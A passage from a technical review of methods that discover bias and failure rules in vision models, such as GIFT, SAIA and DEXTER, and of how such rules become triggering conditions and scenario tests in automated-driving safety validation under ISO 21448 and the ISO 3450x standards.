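The choice of rules made the test easier. The captioning model could not describe changes in shape or size, so the team used only rules about colour and material. For two of the classifiers, the language model produced only one rule, so there was nothing to rank.

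### Why a true rule can score low

The table shows some of the candidates with their scores.

| Classifier's true rule | Candidate | DI | CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan object (ResNet) | Cyan object | 96.8% | 62.2% |
| Cyan object (ResNet) | Cyan metal object | 26.0% | 50.9% |
| Metal object (ResNet) | Metal object | 88.9% | 24.2% |
| Metal object (ResNet) | Red object | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Metal object (ViT) | Metal object | 83.4% | 37.4% |
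| Metal object (ViT) | Red metal object | 14.7% | 36.4% |

"Cyan metal object" is too narrow a rule for the cyan classifier, yet its CaCE is more than twice that of "metal object", the correct rule for the first metal classifier. The narrow rule scores well because adding a cyan metal object also adds a cyan object. For the second metal classifier, the true rule scored one percentage point higher than "red metal object", a difference of about two images in 200.

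If a classifier followed its rule without exception and every edit worked, the true rule would score 100%, so most of the shortfall must come from the tools. The four true rules about material alone scored between 24% and 37%, while all those that mentioned a colour scored above 60%. This is probably because CLEVR has eight colours but only two materials, so a scene with metal objects usually contains several, and the editor has to remove every one. If the editor succeeds with each object 80% of the time, it will remove a single cyan object 80% of the time but all four metal objects in a scene only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

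A CaCE of 24% therefore does not mean that the rule has a 24% probability of being true, and no fixed threshold on the score would prove a rule true. Across the 12 classifiers, the language model proposed 34 rules, of which 11 were true. A threshold low enough to include "metal object" would also include 14 of the 23 wrong or incomplete rules. A threshold of 60% would exclude all 23, but also four of the true rules.

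The correlation filter did as well as the causal test on these images. In all 11 successful cases, the true rule had both the highest DI and the highest CaCE. Colours and materials in CLEVR vary largely independently, so there are few misleading correlations for an intervention to expose. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactual images and change captions lead to the right candidates, but it is much less informative about what the causal test adds.

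For photographs, a high DI with a low CaCE is harder to interpret. The team also examined a classifier that sorts portraits into "old" and "young", for which a receding hairline had a DI of 29.9% and a CaCE of only 2.0%. The classifier may ignore hairlines and rely on other signs of age that accompany them, or the editor may have changed the hairlines unconvincingly. "Metal object" showed the same pattern although it was true. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so someone has to look at the edited images.

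The classifier may also need several signs at once. Glasses alone had a CaCE of 11.5%, and forehead wrinkles and wrinkles around the eyes had 6.5% each, but all three together had 26.8%. A team that dropped every low-scoring condition would therefore miss combinations such as low sun on a wet road.

The scores are also not very stable. In the 2024 version, the CaCE of the receding hairline was 6.5% instead of 2.0%. A safety team therefore should not choose which of two candidates to investigate based on a difference of a few points.

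### A planted bias in driving scenes

The turning classifier came from an earlier study by Zemni and colleagues (2023), who developed OCTET. They trained the classifier on BDD-OIA, a set of city scenes filmed through the windscreen, in which annotators marked what the car could do next. They deliberately biased the training labels by marking images with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right", in addition to images in which the turn really was impossible. Vehicles on the left would not normally prevent a right turn where traffic drives on the right.

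GIFT produced three strong explanations for "cannot turn right". The CaCE values are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions. The DI values come from the 2024 version and the PNS values from the 2025 version.

| Candidate | DI | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% | 53% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% | 47% |
| Dense traffic close to the camera car | 14.0% | 27% | 29% |

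The method found the planted bias but ranked it second. "Dense traffic" may have scored higher partly because of the same bias, since an editor that fills a street with cars will often put some in the left lane. Adding cars only to the other lanes would show how much of the effect remains. The team did not report such an edit, but it did report that dense traffic in the middle lane had a DI of only 0.3%, which suggests that the position of the traffic matters.

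Unlike in CLEVR, the correlation and the causal effect ranked the three candidate explanations in opposite orders. The correlation filter in the 2025 version has a 15% threshold, which would have removed all three explanations at their 2024 DI values, including the planted bias. Developers who use such a filter should test a sample of the rejected candidates.

### What people and language models missed

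Zemni and colleagues had already tested whether people could find the bias. According to Valeo (2025), the participants did not know that the classifier was flawed. Those who saw only images and the classifier's outputs failed to identify the influence of the left lane, while 65% of those who also saw counterfactual images noticed it. A safety review that relied on one person looking at these images would still have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the problem.

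GIFT's result is a single success on a single classifier, so it is not directly comparable with these percentages. A person also has to read the list of explanations and recognise that one makes no sense. Zablocki and colleagues expect the left-lane rule to catch a reader's attention immediately, which seems plausible, but they did not test this with readers.

The team also asked a language model what biases a right-turn classifier might have, without showing it any images. It gave 15 suggestions, including rush hour, bad weather, cycle lanes and the driver's age, but none involved the left lane. Captioning the original and altered images separately did not help either. GH-ESD, by contrast, got most of its useful hypotheses about detectors from a language model's general knowledge.

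The difference probably lies in the kind of weakness. Small or hidden objects are hard for almost any detector, so an informed guess will often be right. The left-lane bias was an accident of one training set, and only evidence from the classifier could reveal it. A safety team will want both informed guesses and evidence from the classifier, because a network can have common weaknesses as well as weaknesses of its own.

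### From a turning classifier to an object detector

The driving experiment is encouraging, but its bias was strong, deliberate and known to the researchers. Biases that arise by accident may be weaker, and several may overlap. Nobody can calculate what share of a real model's rules GIFT finds, because that would require a complete list of those rules.

The classifier also has only two possible outputs for a whole image, while an object detector outputs many boxes with positions and confidence scores. To apply the method to a detector, engineers would have to choose which change in the output to look for, such as the disappearance of the box around one particular pedestrian. The generator might then produce that change by removing the pedestrian from the image. The method would therefore need a constraint that keeps the pedestrian visible, and a check that the constraint worked.

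GIFT does not compare the classifier's outputs with the correct answers, so its rules do not show when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier outputs "cannot turn right" for all of 100 images with a busy left lane, and the turn is actually blocked in 70 of them. The rule "busy left lane means cannot turn right" has a precision of 100% as a behaviour rule but 30% as a failure rule. Engineers need correct labels for the images to calculate the failure rule's precision.

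Errors can enter at every stage. A generator that cannot draw glare will never produce an image pair that points to glare, and some generators cannot move objects, so their pairs reveal nothing about position. In driving scenes, the captioning model has trouble with exact positions and fine details. Because these captions are noisier, the language model needed at least 20 image pairs to find the left-lane bias reliably, compared with about three for the simple rules in CLEVR. The editor in the last stage can fail on instructions such as moving one particular car behind another. Inspection can catch a bad edit, but nothing in the output shows that a rule was missing from the candidates.

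OCTET also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, because it uses them to decide how to change the image. A carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier may not have this access, and an assessor often will not. Developers can avoid this restriction by replacing the generator. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports comparably effective counterfactual images even when the classifier is a black box, meaning that only its outputs are available. *UNBOX* (2026) likewise aims to describe black-box vision models in natural language.

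### An agent that revises its hypotheses

GIFT runs its stages once, and people decide what to try next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates that decision too. It introduces SAIA, an agent built on a language model that can write and run small programs. SAIA can query the model under test, retrieve the images that produce the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. It needs only a score for each image, so it also works on black-box models.

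SAIA begins with a target such as "teddy bear" and experiments until it reaches a conclusion, such as that the model under test responds most strongly to teddy bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then writes descriptions of new images, some with the supposed feature and some without it. An image generator produces the images, and the model under test scores them. If the two groups' scores do not differ enough, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy-bear case, the high scores turned out to depend on a child playing with the bear. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

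To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial models with 18 kinds of known bias. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. One, for example, scores birds high on a beach and lower elsewhere. The team tested each of SAIA's conclusions on 20 generated images, ten that should score high and ten that should score low if the conclusion was right, and counted how many scored as predicted.

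The conclusions became more accurate over successive rounds. They also predicted the scores better than the best of ten independent agents that did not revise their conclusions, so more attempts alone do not explain the improvement. SAIA's advantage was moderate when a language model judged which description was closer to the true bias. For strong biases, the model chose SAIA's description over those of the three alternative methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

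Five further models required two attributes at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. Another five responded to either of two attributes, and SAIA found both in only one. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops searching once it has an explanation that works. The second result is more worrying for a safety analysis, because a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun may also miss them in fog, so the search should continue after one cause is found.

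The agent also did worse on biases that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues attribute this to assumptions in the language model that can lead to confirmation bias. The final check only partly protects against this, because a copy of the same language model chooses the test images.

### Crosswalks and cyclists

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to a version of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, trained for automated driving. According to SAIA, the detector relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and responds most strongly to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. Detection scores were higher in generated images with these features than in those without them.

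This is closer to learned perception in a car than the turning classifier is, and the crosswalk result suggests a danger, because people also cross where there are no markings. The result is still only a lead to follow up, because a lower score may be high enough for the system to report a pedestrian. The two groups of images may also differ in other ways, since people on a crosswalk tend to be in full view and crossing in front of the camera, while people elsewhere may be on a pavement or partly hidden.

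A stricter test would use photographs of pedestrians on crosswalks and erase only the markings. As a control, a separate edit could alter an equally large area of road nearby. If the detector missed more people without the markings than after the control edit, engineers would have a failure rule with a measured effect on the error rate. They could repeat the test with a dummy on a track, first with painted lines and then without.

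### Explanations without data or edits

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs neither training data nor labels, whereas SAIA can draw on a fixed set of images and GIFT starts from images in the classifier's domain. *DEXTER* adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one of the classifier's outputs. A language model then examines the pictures and writes a report on the patterns and biases behind that output.

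This could help a carmaker whose supplier will not share its training data. However, the pictures show what the classifier responds to most strongly, which may differ from anything a car encounters. They also do not show how often a condition occurs on the road, so engineers would have to estimate the coverage of any resulting rule from recordings. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it has responded too weakly, and pictures that produce the strongest response to "pedestrian" can only hint at what was missing.

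Another group of methods uses the network's internal features, which avoids the side effects of image editing. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents TEXTER, which isolates the features that matter for a decision and then translates them into words using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common numerical space. Earlier methods translated the features of the whole image, and their descriptions tended to cover what was visible instead of what had influenced the classifier.

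FaithTrace, the method in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), scores text by a directional derivative, the rate at which an output changes when the values it depends on move slightly in a given direction. A text whose direction has a large derivative strongly influences the prediction, at least near the image in question.

These methods could rank candidates before anyone edits an image, possibly better than a correlation filter does. However, they need access to the network, and they measure its response to changes in internal values that real scenes may never produce. An engineer who finds that "glare" has a strong influence inside a detector still has to add glare to the scene and count the pedestrians the detector misses.

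## When a rule about a model is a triggering condition for a vehicle

Suppose engineers have added glare to a scene and found that the detector misses more pedestrians. This finding concerns a detector, whereas a triggering condition contributes to hazardous behaviour of a vehicle. To get from one to the other, engineers need five premises:

1. The feature in the rule changes the model's output.
2. The changed output is wrong.
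3. The error lasts long enough to matter and survives tracking and sensor fusion.
4. It leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle in some scenario.
5. That scenario can occur inside the ODD.

Most methods for finding rules support the first premise, and some support the second. GIFT supports the first by testing whether adding a concept changes a classifier's output, but it does not compare that output with the right answer. Methods that look for error slices make that comparison, but they do not establish the first premise, because recordings show only that the errors and the feature occur together. SEDE supports both premises by finding nearly identical scenes, some where the network fails and others where it succeeds. None of these methods traces an error through a tracker or to a braking decision.

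The example for all five premises is a detector that misses pedestrians when low sun reflects off a wet road. Its numbers are invented.

### An effect that is also an error

Raising the sun or drying the road in the simulator cuts this detector's miss rate from 40% to 1%, which supports the first premise.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can always establish such causes. A detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of noise or a general appearance that nobody can describe. It may also be impossible to make an image in which only the suspected condition differs. They also argue that developers could estimate the risk without knowing the causes. Developers could divide the ODD into cells according to road, weather and type of object, measure the rate of dangerous error sequences in each cell, and add up the risk.

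The doubt about images dates from 2023 and is somewhat weaker now that image editors can add glare or fog, although the edits need careful controls. The argument about cells is harder to answer. If the cells are fine enough, their error rates may well suffice for a release decision, but someone has to choose the cells. If 0.2% of pedestrians appear in low sun on a wet road, a miss rate of 40% there and 1% everywhere else gives an average of 1.08%, which would not raise concern. Developers can use a discovered rule to decide where to draw a boundary, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggering conditions can help with this.

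Testing the second premise requires knowing the correct answer for the changed scene, which a simulator or a test track supplies. People who label recorded images may overlook someone in the glare, and the test would then count a missed detection as correct.

In a safety analysis, a detector that misses a person is wrong even if no human could find that person in the image, because the car can still hit them and ISO 21448 also covers limits of performance.

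### Errors that outlast the tracker

Czarnecki and Kuwajima measured how many misses in a row the rest of the system can tolerate by injecting errors into a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. As the car approached a stationary vehicle, they suppressed detection of that vehicle for a number of consecutive frames, starting at the worst moment. They ran each test 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed detections, crashed in 17% of the runs with 24, and crashed in all of them with 27.

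The tracker accounts for part of this tolerance, because it bridges nine frames without a detection once the system has found the vehicle. A simplified model of the car gave a safe limit of 16 frames. That limit was too low, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could while the detection was missing.

The number of consecutive missed images that makes a collision unavoidable depends on the scenario. At 70 km/h and ten images a second, with a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, it is twelve on a dry road. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 7 to 5 m/s², it is seven. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish between conditions that affect what the sensors receive and conditions that affect whether a lack of braking leads to harm, and water on the road is both.

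A tracker may not smooth out the errors that a rule identifies in single images. The sun hardly moves in the seven tenths of a second that seven images span, so a pedestrian who is lost in one image will probably be lost in the next. That makes seven misses in a row likely to be more common than the 0.16% of approaches (0.4⁷) that a 40% miss rate would produce if misses were independent. A tracker also has nothing to carry forward if the camera has never detected the pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to test whole approaches and record the output of tracking and fusion, including whether the radar found the pedestrian.

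Good results under other conditions cannot replace such tests. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) presents a test of whether a lidar detector that meets its performance target under one triggering condition also meets it under another. If it does not, the supplier can choose a different confidence threshold for that condition, and the manufacturer can restrict the ODD or add a measure in tracking, fusion or motion planning. The test can also be inconclusive, in which case developers have to record more independent data. A hundred images of one pedestrian at one sunset would count as little more than a single observation.

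### Hazardous behaviour inside the ODD

Engineers support the fourth premise by running the driving system in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what its sensors receive next, and checking whether the system breaks a safety limit. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses only this check and skips the earlier premises. Its scenes are symbolic coordinates rather than realistic images, so a violation does not show that a camera's detector would have made an error.

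This premise can also be too easy to satisfy. Almost any error is dangerous in some scenario if engineers can choose the speed, the distance and when a pedestrian steps out. They should therefore report how severe the outcome is and how narrow the dangerous range is. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated this for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h and brakes gently. Interruptions in braking that total less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash. Only interruptions above 3.57 seconds can cause a crash in the highest severity class, which covers life-threatening injuries.

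The developers could avoid the fifth premise by excluding low sun on wet roads in the ODD specification, but this protects people only if the car detects when it has left its ODD. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the car fails to detect this. It is on a road next to a motorway, but it wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the driver a function meant only for motorways.

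Abbaspour and colleagues explain that a hazard requires an assessment of the remaining risk if it could injure someone and is not controllable in general. This requirement does not depend on how often the hazard occurs.

### Multiplying the factors

If all five premises hold, low sun on a wet road is a triggering condition for this car, and the developers have to estimate how often it will lead to a hazardous event. The table shows two such estimates, both made by multiplying invented figures. One column uses averages that analysts might have looked up separately. In the other, each figure applies only to the cases that remain after the rows above it.

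| Factor | Separate averages | Figures for the actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: pedestrians for whom the car must brake, per kilometre | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exposure: share of them in low sun on a wet road | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate: the detector misses the pedestrian in the first critical image | 40% | 40% |
| Persistence: it also misses the pedestrian in the next six | 0.4⁶ = 0.41% | 25% |
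| Failure to recover: neither another sensor nor the driver brakes in time | 20% | 60% |
| **Hazardous events per billion kilometres** | **1.6** | **120** |

The separate averages overstate exposure, because clouds usually hide the sun when roads are wet. They understate persistence by a factor of about 60, because misses cluster, and they understate the failure to recover, because the sun that blinds the camera also dazzles the driver. The errors partly cancel, but the first result is still about 73 times too low.

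Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example target, which would allow 1,000 events per billion kilometres. Low sun on wet roads uses 12% of this allowance, and it is only one condition among many. An analyst working from the separate averages would estimate 0.16% and probably move on to something else.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result as long as each one is conditional on all the earlier ones, but not when analysts substitute overall averages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes one such dependence in its model, where the driving policy works perfectly when perception detects a hazard in time but can fail once perception has failed.

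Wrongly assuming that two errors are independent matters less when either one is enough to cause the hazard. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat missed detections and underestimates of the car's own speed as independent, and add their probabilities to estimate the risk of hazardous braking. Even if the two errors were related, the sum would at worst be too high, because it double-counts cases where both occur. The assumption becomes dangerous when safety depends on two things not failing together, such as the camera and the driver.

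### Difficult cases

Some rules describe a feature the model ought to rely on. One example is the behaviour rule "the detector reports a pedestrian when the image contains two legs under a torso". Erasing the legs may change the output, but the rule does not describe an error. It becomes useful when engineers check whether the detector still reports pedestrians whose legs are hidden, for example by a low wall or a long coat. If it misses them, hidden legs are a candidate triggering condition.

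A rule can also predict errors well without including their cause. The map coordinate that Kim and colleagues found was such a proxy, and so is the time in the rule "the detector fails after 18:00". If engineers change the clock in the simulator but leave the sun where it is, the errors will not change, so the rule does not satisfy the first premise. Developers can still use the rule for a week or two by switching the function off on a westbound road in the evening while they look for the cause.

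Other rules describe the model accurately but don't lead to hazardous vehicle behavior. Suppose a detector misclassifies cyclists seen from the front as pedestrians, an error that may last for the whole approach. If the planner keeps the same distance from cyclists and pedestrians and brakes the same way for both, the error has no hazardous effect.

The same detector could be dangerous with a different planner. Suppose the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, and the new planner uses an object's class to predict its motion. The planner predicts a walking speed of 5 km/h, or about 4 metres in three seconds, but a cyclist at 20 km/h covers about 17 metres. The car may then turn across the path of a bicycle that is much closer than predicted. Developers therefore need to record which planner they tested with a rule, and test again when the planner changes. A change of planner can also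 reduce the danger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest larger safety margins in later components as one way to make a system less sensitive to perception errors.

The five premises also do not cover every triggering condition. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the car passes parked vehicles, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian hidden from its view. The insufficiency is that the car does not correctly predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians. Even a perfect detector would not detect this pedestrian, so engineers could never find the condition by studying a detector's mistakes.

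### Driving models without a perception output

Some driving models, called end-to-end models, map camera images directly to a planned path. They may have no list of detected pedestrians to compare with the ground truth, and no separate tracker to compensate for detection errors. For these models, the first premise concerns a change in the planned path. The second premise is harder to state because several paths may be safe in the same scene.

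Several studies from 2026 remove objects from camera images and measure how far a driving model's path moves. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA, on 210 crowded scenes from Boston and Singapore. An image editor replaced one object at a time with plausible background, producing 3,062 pairs of images. The model received a single front-camera image, with the other cameras blanked. For each pair, the team averaged the model's sampled paths for each image and measured the distance between the two averages.

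Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had a larger effect (0.76 metres) than green ones (0.23). These averages look sensible, but the results for individual objects were unstable. The team repeated the test with three random seeds, and only 40% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Larger objects tended to have more effect, but removing them requires larger edits, so a sham edit of the same size would be a useful control.

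Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's path in 49.3% of cases, about what one would expect if the size of the shift were unrelated to whether the path got better or worse. Among the objects with the largest effects, the two were almost uncorrelated. The study gives good evidence for the first premise, that some types of object influence the path, but the shifts do not identify errors.

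A small shift is also hard to interpret, because these models receive more than images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,000 images with different routes and records of the car's past motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features alone and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and past motion. If engineers erase a stopped lorry from the image but keep the record of the car braking for it, the model may keep braking because of that record. An unchanged path would therefore not prove that the model had ignored the lorry.

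Some models also write a sentence explaining what they are about to do, and engineers might hope to use it in place of a perception output. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They removed the object that each model had given as its reason (104 objects for AutoVLA, and 164 and 157 for two versions of Alpamayo) and excluded edits that left traces of the object. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from right to left while its planned path stayed about the same.

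The mismatch also appeared in unedited scenes. When Alpamayo-1.5's sentences described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 66 of 74 for AutoVLA. Engineers who treated Alpamayo's sentences as its perception output would therefore often draw the wrong conclusion about its driving. To give a sense of scale, Manalu and colleagues compared path changes with the effect of blanking all the cameras, which moved the average path by 2.6 to 3.3 metres. They point out that a larger change is not necessarily less safe.

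A change inside the model is even further from a hazard. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the vehicle ahead, inserted a pedestrian, or changed the scene to night or rain, using 400 pairs of images for each edit. They measured how far their model's internal representation of the scene moved relative to its original size. The average was 0.74 for the vehicle and pedestrian edits and 0.52 for night and rain. They count the lower sensitivity to night and rain as an advantage, but this is debatable because a car should allow for longer braking distances in the rain. They did not measure the planned path in this test, so it does not establish even the first premise.

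Closed-loop tests can give very different results from comparisons of planned paths. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, degraded the images given to the model Impromptu-VLA. They measured its path error on recorded drives and its safety score in a simulator, where its driving affected the situations it faced next.

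| Change to the images | Path error on recorded drives | Safety score in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed completely | +7.1% | −14.6% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | +2.6% | −31.5% |
| Blocks of the encoded image shuffled | +4.5% | +8.0% |

Reducing the resolution affected the path least but safety most. Shuffling the blocks made the path less accurate but the driving safer, possibly because the model drove more cautiously. Engineers who ranked the three conditions by path error would have put them in the wrong order for safety. Even with intact images, the model collided in 76.6% of the simulated scenarios, so the exact percentages may not apply to a model that drives better.

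The effect also varies between scenarios. *When and How Severely* (2026) concludes that an ODD specification for such a model needs two entries for each scenario: the amount of image noise at which the model leaves its safe limits, and the severity of the resulting failures.

To test low sun on a wet road, engineers would simulate the same crossing many times with and without these conditions, feed each new image back to the model, and count the runs in which the car does not stop. This tests the first four premises together. If the car fails more often with the sun and the water, the engineers know that the combination is dangerous for this car, but not whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly.

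## Using discovered rules in scenario-based validation

To test low sun on a wet road in a closed loop, engineers need many versions of the same crossing, and they must decide which versions to run and what counts as a pass. They usually organise these decisions through scenario-based validation, in which they describe the situations a vehicle may meet, select tests from them, run the tests in a simulator or on a track, and compare the vehicle's behaviour with criteria set in advance. A discovered rule can help them decide where to concentrate the tests.

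### From a description to a single test

Engineers describe scenarios at three main levels of detail:

- **Functional scenario:** a description in words, such as "a car approaches a pedestrian who steps onto a wet road with the low sun behind them".
- **Logical scenario:** the same situation as parameters with ranges, and often with probability distributions. The car drives at 50 to 70 km/h, the pedestrian steps out 40 to 60 metres ahead, and the sun is 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon.
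- **Concrete scenario:** one test with every parameter fixed, such as 64 km/h, 47 metres and 8 degrees.

A logical scenario with six parameters and ten possible values for each already contains a million concrete scenarios, so nobody runs them all.

Scenarios come from several sources. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Of these, 157 used simulation-generated test cases, 87 ran tests in the real world, 73 reconstructed real events, 63 replayed recordings and 37 used predefined tests, and many used more than one source. Recordings contain few rare events, and predefined tests cover only what their writers thought of. A failure rule adds a source of scenarios based on the errors of the system under test.

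### The ISO 3450x standards

A family of ISO standards covers test scenarios for automated driving. All the published ones are still in their first editions.

| Standard | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34501 | October 2022 | Vocabulary |
| ISO 34502 | November 2022 | Framework for evaluating safety with scenarios |
| ISO 34503 | August 2023 | How to specify an ODD |
| ISO 34504 | 2024 | How to categorise scenarios |
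| ISO 34505 | June 2025 | How to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases |

ISO is also preparing ISO/PAS 34507, a controlled form of natural language for describing scenarios, which has reached the committee-draft stage.

The ISO 34502 framework, which developers must apply together with ISO 21448, covers only limited-access highways (ISO, 2022). The country-road examples here are therefore outside its scope, although the same steps would work for them. Developers first specify what the tests should show and which scenarios are relevant. They then look for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and call any scenario with a risk factor "critical". They derive concrete tests from these scenarios, assign each test to a simulator, track or road, run it and evaluate the results.

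The term "risk factor" is broader than "triggering condition". A wet road is a risk factor for every car because it lengthens braking distances, but it is a triggering condition only for a system whose reaction to it contributes to hazardous behaviour.

The scenario analysis in ISO 34502 considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and deliberately leaves out the weaknesses of particular machine-learning algorithms, so one catalogue of scenarios can serve many vehicles. Developers look for those weaknesses in a separate analysis of the system, and the results can become additional test scenarios. A discovered rule about one detector's misses belongs in this separate analysis.

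Developers can set a pass criterion as a limit on frequency, such as the maximum share of a scenario's runs in which the car may fail. They can also compare the system with a reference driver and require it to prevent every accident that a competent and careful human would prevent. Low sun complicates this comparison because it dazzles people too. But a careful driver would probably slow down, so a system that kept driving at 70 km/h into the glare could fail the comparison even if a human at that speed would also have seen nothing.

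### Turning a rule into a test set

Suppose software has found the rule "the detector misses pedestrians when the sun is below 15 degrees and the road is wet". The rule's two conditions set the ranges of two parameters in a logical scenario. Speed, distance and clothing are not in the rule, so they vary over the ranges the ODD allows.

Tests inside the rule's range can show that the failure occurs there, but not that the rule's conditions matter. Engineers therefore also test scenarios just outside the range, where one condition is removed, and scenarios far from it. They should use the same 200 combinations of speed, distance and clothing in each group, so that only the rule's conditions, sun and water, differ. These combinations should be new, because the ones that led to the rule would probably confirm it. The numbers in this example are invented.

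| Group | Sun | Road | Runs | Pedestrian detected late | Car failed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the rule | 2–14° | Wet | 200 | 80 (40%) | 58 (29%) |
| Just outside | 16–20° | Wet | 200 | 66 (33%) | 48 (24%) |
| Water removed | 2–14° | Dry | 200 | 4 (2%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Low sun removed | 45–60° | Wet | 200 | 2 (1%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Far from the rule | 45–60° | Dry | 200 | 2 (1%) | 0 (0%) |

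Removing either condition nearly eliminates late detections, so the combination matters. But the 15-degree limit is too low, because the car fails almost as often with the sun at 16 to 20 degrees. Engineers should sample higher angles until they find where the failures stop. If they had tested only inside the rule, they would have confirmed it and missed the failures above 15 degrees.

In the group with high sun and a wet road, the car failed to stop five times but detected the pedestrian late only twice, so at least three of the failures must have another cause. At 70 km/h and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car needs about 38 metres to stop, which leaves almost no time to react to a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A lower speed on wet roads would help in those runs, but better perception would not. Scoring only the car's behaviour would not have distinguished these failures from those involving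 late detection.

The last group had no failures, but with only 200 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The table also doesn't give the overall failure rate on the road. The car failed in 112 of the 1,000 runs, but that proportion depends mainly on how many tests the engineers placed in the dangerous range. To estimate the risk on the road, they have to weight each group's failure rate by how often its conditions occur there.

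To become a test case under ISO 34505, each concrete scenario also needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and an expected result (ISO, 2025). After the run, engineers following the standard compare the test they specified with the one that took place. For example, if the car brakes early for a shadow, the pedestrian may step out at the wrong distance, and the run no longer tests the rule.

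Software can check this by evaluating conditions, written as logical formulas, at each moment of a simulated drive, as in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022). In one formula, a pedestrian counts as crossing if, at some point, they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. A similar formula could confirm that the low sun, the water and the pedestrian coincided.

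### An agent that generates edge cases

Engineers can also search for failures first and derive the rule afterwards. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander use two language models for this search, both small enough to run on a laptop. One model writes scenarios as structured text, the other criticises them, and the first revises them. The game engine Unity then runs each scenario 50 times. If the system fails often enough, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it writes different ones.

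The system under test is a simulated robot, not a car. It has to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting any obstacles, which it senses with seven lidar beams. The team defines a triggering condition as follows:

TC(θ) = 1 if g(AS(t)) < 0 at any time t between 0 and T, and 0 otherwise

Here θ is a concrete scenario, AS is the autonomous system, and T is the end of the run. The function g measures how well the system meets a requirement, such as minimum clearance from obstacles, and is negative when the system violates it.

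The team relates this search to several clauses of ISO 21448. Under clause 7, a violation identifies a triggering condition and the weakness it exposes. Under clause 8, engineers retrain the robot or add safeguards. The tests also contribute to the verification strategy in clause 9 and to the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios in clauses 10 and 11.

The definition gives each layout a yes-or-no label, even though the robot behaves partly at random. If the robot fails in 2% of runs on a layout, 64% of 50-run tests will include at least one failure, so the same layout could be labeled a triggering condition one day and "known safe" the next. Reporting each layout's failure rate would avoid this.

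The team compared 512 scenarios from the agent with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0% of the runs with one random generator and 79.6% with the other. It completed fewer of the agent's scenarios and hit more obstacles in them. However, the agent usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed. Both random generators used 1 to 20 tiles, and one placed 1 to 10 obstacles while the other placed 5 to 10. A fairer comparison would use random layouts that also had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. Some of the agent's scenarios exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, and a failure in one of those is weak evidence about the specified domain. The robot had also trained only with obstacles of size 1, but the test obstacles were as large as size 3.

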